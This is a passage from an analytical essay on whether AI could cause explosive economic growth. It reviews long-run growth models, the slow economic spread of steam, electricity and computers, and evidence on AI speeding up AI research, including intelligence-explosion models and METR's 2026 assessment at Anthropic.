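This is a lot to infer from two jumps. Hanson himself says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, and the statistics don't show what would cause one. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if history consists of separate modes, as in Hanson's model, growth should be slower while the present mode lasts than it would be under continuous acceleration, and might then become much faster. The next ten years could therefore be uneventful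 without counting for or against his model.

### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman returned to continuous acceleration, but he used gross world product (GWP) instead of population because he thought output was a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. He also added randomness, since a plague or the fall of an empire can delay growth for centuries and an equation like von Foerster's doesn't account for such events.

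In Roodman's model, a random shock nudges the growth rate at every instant, and each shock affects everything that follows. He fitted the model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, then ran it many times from the same starting point to generate alternative histories of the world economy. In one of the first 20 runs, growth exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE. The real history mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 runs.

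Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, a weaker response than von Foerster or Kremer found, but still enough for output to reach infinity. Starting from GWP in 2019, the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but the probability of no explosion ever was only about one in 10^69.

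That tiny probability holds only if the model is correct, and Roodman gives several reasons to doubt that it is. He refitted the model using only the data before a given date, then checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so the nineteenth century looks like a break with earlier history. Since 1990, output has been low relative to the predictions four times in a row. Recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

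Leaving out the random shocks, the growth rate is 1/(Bτ), where τ is the number of years left until the infinity. With B at 0.55 and the infinity in 2047, growth in 2025 should have been about 8%, but it was 3.4%. Starting the same formula from 3.4% growth in 2025 puts the infinity more than 30 years later, in about 2080.

Even taken at face value, Roodman's curve implies less growth in the coming decade than many people assume. Output would rise a little over threefold between 2026 and 2036, which easily passes the additive thousand-year test but falls far short of the 19-fold rise in the table. Most of the growth comes at the very end of the curve, with output rising almost 80-fold between 2036 and 2046.

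Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. New inventions take time to spread, and any delay, however short, keeps output finite, though it could still become extremely large. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up to his model, the explosive growth turned into a collapse. He takes the model as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could either surge or crash, with AI the most plausible cause of a surge.

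Roodman's stronger argument concerns the standard economic model of growth, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. It produces steady growth because it assumes that technology improves at a steady rate, whatever happens to the economy. Solow once joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any limit eventually, and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". But rich societies spend more on research than poor ones. When Roodman changed the model so that output funded technology as well as workers, machines and education, steady growth almost never occurred.

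His worked example shows why. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four units, from two to six. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

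This weakens the assumption that 3% growth is the natural state, but it does not show that growth will accelerate soon, since income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about two centuries. Roodman accepts that he cannot tell whether this steady growth is a pause in the acceleration or a permanent change.

### Can the ancient figures carry the argument?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel made the most detailed case against a smooth acceleration. He argued that the early data are too poor to show the shape of the curve, and that a single large jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the record about as well as a steady speed-up.

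The early output figures also depend on the guesswork that Newberry found in ancient population estimates, which is a more serious problem than wide margins of error. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so economists estimate earlier output by multiplying population by a subsistence income. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is four million people times $400 each. Fitting the same kind of curve to population and to output is therefore much closer to one test than to two. And if historians filled the gaps between a few better-known dates with smooth lines, a smooth equation would fit their figures well whatever really happened.

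The objection about a single jump is also hard to dismiss. If output grew by 0.1% a year until 1800 and by 3% a year afterward, for reasons unrelated to its size, the economy would still be smaller in every slow year than in any fast one. A researcher who fitted von Foerster's equation to this history would find that B is greater than zero, and the equation would project infinite output, although size never affected growth.

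Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, which would make growth exactly proportional to size. Roodman argued that the important question is whether B is greater than zero, since any positive value leads to infinity, and his estimate of 0.55 is well above zero. He is right about the mathematics, but the imaginary world with one jump would also produce a positive B, so his reply does not settle which story is true. His own finding about the nineteenth century also fits Garfinkel's account rather well.

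Maddison's figures offer some support for Roodman. Growth in world output rose from under 0.02% a year between the years 1 and 1000 to about 0.2% a year between 1000 and 1820, before steam power had changed much outside Britain. If those figures are roughly right, growth was speeding up before the jump that came with industrialization. However, the first period includes the fall of Rome, so its growth may have been unusually slow.

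Holden Karnofsky relied on accelerating growth in a series of essays about this century's importance. He later wrote in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, that the past data were a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. That description seems fair for the long run.

Evidence from recent times goes against this argument. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, grows by a constant percentage. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that it instead rises by a constant amount. If a country's productivity rises from 100 to 102 in one year, it will later rise from 200 to 202 in a year, so its percentage growth halves. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts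 fit it too. If so, productivity in modern economies has grown more slowly than exponentially.

Like Hanson, Philippon finds that growth in the more distant past sped up in steps. The yearly gains stayed the same size for long periods and then became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Nobody has a formula that predicts when the next step will come.

### Machines in place of people

Kremer's loop stopped because extra output no longer led to extra people. Those who expect AI to bring explosive growth argue that it could restore the loop. A society cannot turn money directly into human researchers, but it can turn money into computers within a year or two. If those computers run AI systems that do research as well as people do, extra output would buy more computers, which would produce more ideas, which would raise output again.

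A small change to the earlier model shows how strong this could be. Suppose machines can do every kind of work, so that output is Y = A × M, where A is the level of technology and M is the number of machines. If society spends a fixed share s of its output on building more machines, their number grows at a rate of sA, ignoring wear and tear. Each improvement in technology permanently raises that rate. In Kremer's model, faster growth required more people, and human biology limited how fast the population could rise. Machines have no such limit, although factories, energy and raw materials would impose others.

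The result depends heavily on machines being able to do "every kind of work". If people remain essential for even a few tasks, extra machines add less and less output, just as extra farmers did on a fixed amount of land. Growth then keeps accelerating only if technology improves fast enough to compensate. Formal models of AI-driven growth largely depend on this condition.

Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a curve fitted mostly to centuries when extra output led to larger populations. That link had broken in the leading economies long before 2019, so the curve can't be used to predict when AI might replace it. The history better supports the conditional claim that growth tended to speed up when extra output could produce more minds. Whether output can do so again before 2036 depends on what AI systems can do and how cheaply companies can build and run them, neither of which can be inferred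 from Stone Age population estimates.

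## How quickly earlier technologies changed economies and lives

The technologies people most often compare with AI are steam power, electricity and computers. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them and they prompt further inventions. Each brought large gains in productivity, but only decades after its invention.

### Slow growth during the Industrial Revolution

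*AI 2027* and Hassabis both compared AI's future impact with that of the Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date in Britain from the 1760s to the 1830s. Growth was slow by modern standards. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) estimated that British output grew 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7% from 1780 to 1831, and 2.4% from 1831 to 1873.

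Much of this growth came from a larger workforce. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares output per worker with real wages, meaning what a worker's earnings could buy, setting both at 100 in 1770.

| Year | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 |
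| 1850 | 154 | 149 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 |

Real wages rose by only 12% in the first 50 years. Economists disagree about how far wages lagged behind output, a gap that the historian Robert Allen named "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who accused industrialists of growing rich on workers' misery. In one widely quoted comparison, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages rose by 12%. Crafts's figures are 38% and 21%, and two other recent estimates of wage growth are 35% and 47%. Even the highest of these is only about 0.6% a year.

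These gains were small, but they broke with the past. Britain's population was growing by more than 1% a year, and Crafts calculated that real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820 if they had responded to population growth as they did in earlier centuries.

Output per worker would have to grow by 5.7% a year to rise as much in nine years as it did in Britain in the 90 years to 1860. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but China has grown faster for decades at a time. Hassabis's "10 times faster" is therefore a fairly modest forecast if the comparison is with growth during the Industrial Revolution, but an enormous one if it includes everything that followed.

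Some people's lives changed much faster than the averages, because a new technology can ruin an occupation within a generation while national productivity hardly changes. In Britain, spinning machines made yarn cheap, which increased demand for weavers. The number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then power looms took over the work. Pay was back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers remained by 1850.

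### Why steam took so long

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts measured steam's contribution to growth in output per worker in two parts. The first is the growth in steam horsepower per worker, multiplied by the share of national income that steam engines earned. The second is the money saved as steam power became cheaper, also as a share of national income.

Steam's contribution to growth peaked between 1850 and 1870, at least 80 years after Watt's patent. Before 1800, steam added about 0.01 percentage points of growth a year. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.02 points of growth a year, and Crafts assumed no saving from cheaper power in those decades. Including railways, steam's contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830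 and 1850 and 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870.

Early steam engines burned too much coal to be worth buying in most places. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to do the work that a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine did with five. In 1830, Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. Most of the economy also made little use of steam. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of workers.

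Crafts's method leaves out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories and cities that better engines made possible. He thinks most of these came after 1850. If he is right, including them would raise the estimate of steam's effect but would not show that it came earlier.

### The largest break on record

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser compared six measures of human well-being from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity (as a stand-in for technology) and the share of people living in democracies. All six start changing much faster shortly after 1800. No other event in recorded history changed them nearly as much, not even the fall of Rome or the Black Death, which by his estimate killed almost a tenth of the world's population.

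Average world life expectancy probably stayed within a range of about five years before industrialization, but by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years.

Muehlhauser's early figures are as rough as other ancient estimates, and his smooth line for life expectancy before 1800 is an assumption. He found no long-run measure of happiness or social life, and he warns that the Industrial Revolution may not have caused all the changes that followed it. But errors of this kind are too small to explain the gap between five years and 36.

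Most of the improvement in living standards came long after the Industrial Revolution. The estimates that Muehlhauser used put the world's average income at no more than $200 a year up to 1800, $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000, at 1990 prices. More than nine-tenths of the rise since 1800 came in the twentieth century. Health in the new industrial towns was terrible at first. In 1840, people in Manchester could expect to live about 20 years less than people in rural Surrey, according to the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*. Research published on the LSE blog (2022) combined several measures of welfare, taking account of longer working hours and rising inequality, and found that welfare in Britain rose between 1760 and 1850, but a fifth less than GDP per person suggests.

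The Industrial Revolution was important because growth continued afterwards. Earlier bursts of invention had faded, but this one led to steady research and improvement. Even a careful observer with perfect statistics would have found little sign in 1830 of the growth to come. AI could likewise start a transformation as large without completing much of it by 2036.

### Rebuilding the factory around the electric motor

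Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but factories were slow to adopt electric motors. The economic historian Paul David reported in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) that these motors supplied less than half of 1% of mechanical power in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. They passed 50% only around 1920. David and Wright calculated in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) that manufacturing productivity, after allowing for both labour and machinery, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

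The delay came largely from how factories delivered power to their machines. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and the walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafting, each driving a group of machines.

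This saved some energy, but energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs. The larger savings came from giving every machine its own motor. Without shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) collects estimates that moving materials had accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Workers could also alter or repair one department without stopping the whole plant.

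Most owners would not scrap a working factory to get these benefits. They waited until the old plant wore out, power from regional utilities became cheap, and investment boomed in the 1920s. Labour had also become more expensive, with the United States having almost ended mass immigration from Europe. Hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think the new factories and the new labour market together caused the surge in productivity. Other researchers credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

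Damron studied records from individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Factories that switched to electricity increased their output and productivity compared with those that did not, but many went years without switching. Those running on water power were slower to switch than those running on steam, and partnerships were slower than corporations, which probably found it easier to raise money. Being close to a hydroelectric plant helped only within about 30 kilometres. Farms were slower still, and in 1930 only a tenth of American farms had electricity.

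Countries that started later moved faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. By 1930, Japan had switched to electric power more completely than America had. It could import a mature technology and had fewer old steam plants to replace. Part of the American delay was therefore time spent working out how to use electricity, which other countries did not have to repeat.

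### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Computers seemed to repeat this pattern in the 1980s. Robert Solow (1987) wrote in *We'd better watch out* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that computers were at the stage electric motors had reached in about 1900, and that businesses would need decades to reorganise around computers.

Growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to 2.5% between 1995 and 2000, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Contributions to growth in labor productivity, 1973–2008*. The contribution from making and using information technology rose from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, enough to account for the whole increase. Between 2000 and 2008 that contribution fell to about 1.1 points, but productivity kept growing at 2.5% a year because businesses outside the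 technology industry had become more efficient, perhaps because they were learning to use the computers they had bought.

David's analogy correctly suggested that productivity growth would rise, but it was little help in predicting when. American factories used little electricity in 1900, and their productivity surged in the 1920s. On the same timetable, the computer surge would have come around 2010, but by then productivity growth had already risen and fallen again. The analogy is also hard to disprove because it allows for a delay of any length.

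Crafts thought the real puzzle was why anyone had expected more from computers so soon. Between 1974 and 1990, the period Solow complained about, computers added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, more than steam ever added in Britain. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices generously for quality, but Crafts estimated that effect at about 0.2 points, too small to reverse the comparison.

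Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, gave another reason for slow early growth, which is that official statistics miss much of what businesses build when they adopt a new technology. Productivity first looks worse than it is and later looks better, so the error over time traces the shape of a J. It works like this:

1. A company buys computers and also pays its staff to redesign procedures, write software and train one another. Statisticians count the computers as investment, but mostly overlook the new procedures and skills, although these will be useful for years.
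2. The staff's working time still counts as an input. If 10 of 100 workers spend a year on the redesign, the company might sell 10% less with the same workforce. Its measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the redesign is worth every penny it cost.
3. Once the work is finished, the 10 workers return to their old jobs, and the better procedures raise sales to 10% above the original level. Compared with the year of the redesign, output has risen by 22% with no visible increase in inputs. The statistics now exaggerate the improvement, because part of it is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.
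4. When the company is replacing old procedures about as fast as they become obsolete, the two errors roughly cancel out.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used the stock market to estimate the uncounted investment. When a company's market value rose by more than it had visibly invested, they treated the difference as the value of things such as procedures and training. In a revised version of their paper, they reported that American productivity after this adjustment was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. For AI, they found small but growing effects. A weakness of the method is that share prices also rise when investors get carried away or when a company gains the power to charge more.

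Customers actually get fewer goods in the second step of the J-curve, so it isn't that the benefits arrived early and nobody noticed. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy within a decade must expect both the investment and its rewards to come within those ten years.

### Gordon's special century

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the great change in American life took place between 1870 and 1970 and that nothing since has matched it. He supports this largely by comparing households at different dates.

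In 1870, the typical American home had no electricity, running water or indoor toilet. Women carried in water for cooking and washing, and carried the dirty water out. Gordon cites an estimate that a North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying water. By 1940, nearly every city home had electric light, and most had running water and a flush toilet. By 1970, these had reached most of the countryside, along with refrigerators, cars and televisions. Someone today would have far less trouble cooking dinner in a 1970 kitchen than someone from 1970 would have had in an 1870 one.

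Gordon also asks people whether they would rather keep the technology of 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, or have everything invented in the following decade but give up running water and indoor toilets. Almost everyone chooses the 2002 technology.

Productivity figures support Gordon. David estimated that American productivity grew by about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 and 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989, after adjusting for the quality of labour and machinery. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) summarises Gordon's explanation that inventions such as electric lighting and running water were the easier gains, and that fewer of these remain.

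The statistics may miss the benefits of digital goods, many of which are free, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work by Syverson, a co-author, that found this kind of error too small to explain the slowdown. Their adjustment for uncounted investment adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between 2004 and 2017. Official figures also missed much of the improvement in earlier goods, as Nordhaus showed for light.

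Gordon's household comparisons are more open to question. People would choose an indoor toilet over the inventions of almost any decade, including most of those between 1870 and 1970, so the choice mainly shows how much they value toilets. His evidence also comes from the United States. Hundreds of millions of people in China and India have gained electricity and running water for the first time since 1970, so for them household life has changed fastest in recent decades.

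Gordon's argument is weakest as a forecast. Homes can be connected to water and electricity only once, but that doesn't limit what else people might invent. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, a long-standing critic of Gordon's pessimism, argues that better scientific tools will keep opening up new fields. Gordon's account is persuasive as history, and it shows that even the fastest transformation of daily life took decades. In American city homes, most of that change took about 70 years, from 1870 to 1940.

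### Have the delays become shorter?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner after rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. The date a technology first appears in a country is therefore a poor guide to when it changes most people's lives.

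The delay between invention and large productivity gains also seems to have shortened:

| Technology | Starting point | Largest productivity gains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | About 80 years |
| Electricity, United States | First power stations, 1881 | 1919–1929 | About 40 years |
| Computers, United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | From 1995 | About 25 years |

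The series is weak evidence that AI will need only ten or fifteen years, because three cases are very few and the delays depend on the starting point chosen. Counting from the first electronic computers of the 1940s instead of the microprocessor would double the last delay to about 50 years, longer than electricity's.

Crafts's research on AI and earlier technologies identified three causes of the delay before a new technology changes the economy, according to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*: the technology needs many small improvements, its price falls gradually, and businesses take time to reorganise.

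The first two should hold AI back much less than they held back steam. The yearly cost of a steam horsepower fell fivefold over the 80 years from 1830 to 1910, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running AI falls tenfold in one year.

Reorganisation is harder to judge. Kishtainy expects AI to need new ways of working, as steam, electricity and computers did, though he thinks its effects will come sooner. People who expect a much faster change reply that AI can do the reorganising itself. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI system can redesign a company's procedures, write the software to connect them, and train the staff. A method that works in one company could spread to thousands of others within weeks, whereas engineers took decades to learn how to lay out an electric factory.

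AI might also need less reorganisation. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor changed little because energy was a small part of a factory's costs. Wages make up more than half of costs in most economies, so an AI system that could take over a worker's tasks could save a great deal of money even if the rest of the business stayed the same. Garfinkel, who doubted that history shows a smooth acceleration, accepts a version of this point. In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023), he argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually, but that AI able to replace human labour in most areas would probably bring unusually profound change, comparable only to the beginnings of farming and industry.

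However, ignorance was only one of the obstacles to electrification. Factory owners in North Carolina could read about the advantages of electric motors and visit mills that already had them. Many still waited because they had already invested in water wheels, could not raise the money for new equipment, or were too far from a power station. Better advice would not have removed these obstacles. AI could greatly shorten the delay in work that people do entirely on computers, where a new company can start with little equipment. For factories, farms and hospitals, a decade is short even compared with the 25 years that computers took.

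## Whether AI can take over and speed up AI research

Researchers do nearly all AI research on computers, so it avoids many of the delays that slowed electrification. They can try a better way of training a model without rebuilding a factory, and the people who build AI models are among the first to use them. If AI comes to do the work of human researchers and then multiplies the supply of that work, both should happen first in AI research.

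### Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, put forward the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
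4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", in Good's words, which Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, quote. (R&D is research and development.)

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth is less certain, because each new machine might be only slightly better than the last and take longer to design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and it presumably helped Xerox's own engineers develop the next photocopier a little sooner, but this feedback loop faded almost at once.

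### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Eth and Davidson imagine AI that can do everything an AI company's researchers do. They assume the company gets no new computers, so all further progress has to come from software, which includes training algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model.

Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones, but each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on a ratio, *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research effort. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above one, because the extra effort more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and slows down if *r* is below one.

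Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this into a formula. Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*/*r* − *p*) times as long as the one before, where *p* measures how much extra researchers help. If *p* were one, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice *p* is lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share computers for their experiments. In the exponent, −*p* is the speedup from extra researchers and *p*/*r* is the slowdown from harder problems.

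Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 100 days. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 days | 400 days | 2,263 days | About 20 years |
| 1 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 1.2 | 94 days | 79 days | 59 days | 782 days |
| 2 | 84 days | 50 days | 21 days | 517 days |

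If *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 630 days, the same kind of infinity as in von Foerster's equation. Davidson and Houlden avoid it by assuming that software has a maximum possible efficiency and that *r* falls to zero as software approaches it.

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. In image recognition, for example, the computing needed to run the best algorithms at a given standard fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. After adjusting for the computing that experiments require, Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They give roughly 60% odds that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

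This is weak evidence for a figure so close to the dividing line. Researchers' computing power also grew greatly in the years the data come from, and it is hard to tell how much software progress there would have been without that increase. In the table, a ratio of 1.2 cuts the time for ten doublings by only about a fifth.

Much of the speed-up that Davidson and Houlden forecast comes from the initial switch to AI researchers. They assume that a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would make software progress about eight times faster, with a range from two to 32. They give a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years. They call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the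 exact numbers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that such an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Training time is another obstacle, since each new model can take months to train no matter how quickly researchers think. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten training too. That is true, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner cannot use the same gain to train a more capable model.

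### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

No company has yet automated all of its AI research, but METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, looked for signs that partial automation was already speeding up research at Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

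METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how the index is analysed. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought that figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

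METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

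Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers must rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure in particular, because the reasons for it are among the parts removed.

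There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The result also seems to have surprised people close to the subject. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement", or AI improving AI.

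Anthropic had reasons to prefer either a high or a low figure, since faster progress might attract investors but a doubling caused by AI is a warning threshold in its safety policy. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

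A harder problem is defining "twice as fast" for something like intelligence. One more degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works this way, so equal gains in a score aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. If companies get better at training models for the kinds of tasks in the tests, scores could rise faster while more general ability kept improving at its old pace.

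Public data give some reason to worry about this. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but they mostly covered programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models, and not at unreleased ones, could see a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

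### Ten times the labour, or more computers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026) estimates the multiple in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty.
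2. Finding better software takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two are equally important and the computers do not change, the speed-up is the square root of the increase in labour. Speeding up software two- to threefold therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

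Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is close to Cotra's estimate but adds little support for it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

The amount of code that researchers write is an equally poor guide. Suppose they spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could finish only twice as many projects. Kwa, another METR researcher, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if the other work is a strict bottleneck. Clark's figure of almost ten times as much code means either that the bottleneck at Anthropic is not strict or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

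More computers for experiments may explain part of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but computing for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computers. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a fixed number of computers, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times the labour. If computers and labour grew together, it would take only 2.5 times as much of each. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra computers brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

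This matters for the feedback loop as well as for dividing the credit. If using each improvement in AI requires more computers, the loop can run only as fast as companies can buy chips and find electricity. Two weeks before Tadepalli, Davidson (2026) argued in *Updates from METR report* that the study ruled out the strictest view of computing as a bottleneck, because labour had grown and computing had not accelerated. That conclusion is much weaker if Tadepalli is right about the experiments.

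Even Davidson was more convinced that AI would soon automate AI research than that an intelligence explosion would follow. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and the advantages of some algorithms may appear only in larger and larger training runs. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in November and was more confident than Davidson that progress would accelerate. Davidson estimated that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration.

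Regular figures from every large laboratory would help show how much of any speed-up comes from AI and how much from extra computers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI and how companies divide their computing between uses. Several years of figures on the computing used for experiments would directly test Tadepalli's argument.

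### The trends behind the forecast

MacAskill and Moorhouse based their forecast on growth rates up to March 2025, and most of these have held or risen since.

| Input | Yearly growth, as of March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | 4.5-fold |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3-fold |
| Improvements made after the main training | 3-fold |
| Human research effort | About 4% |

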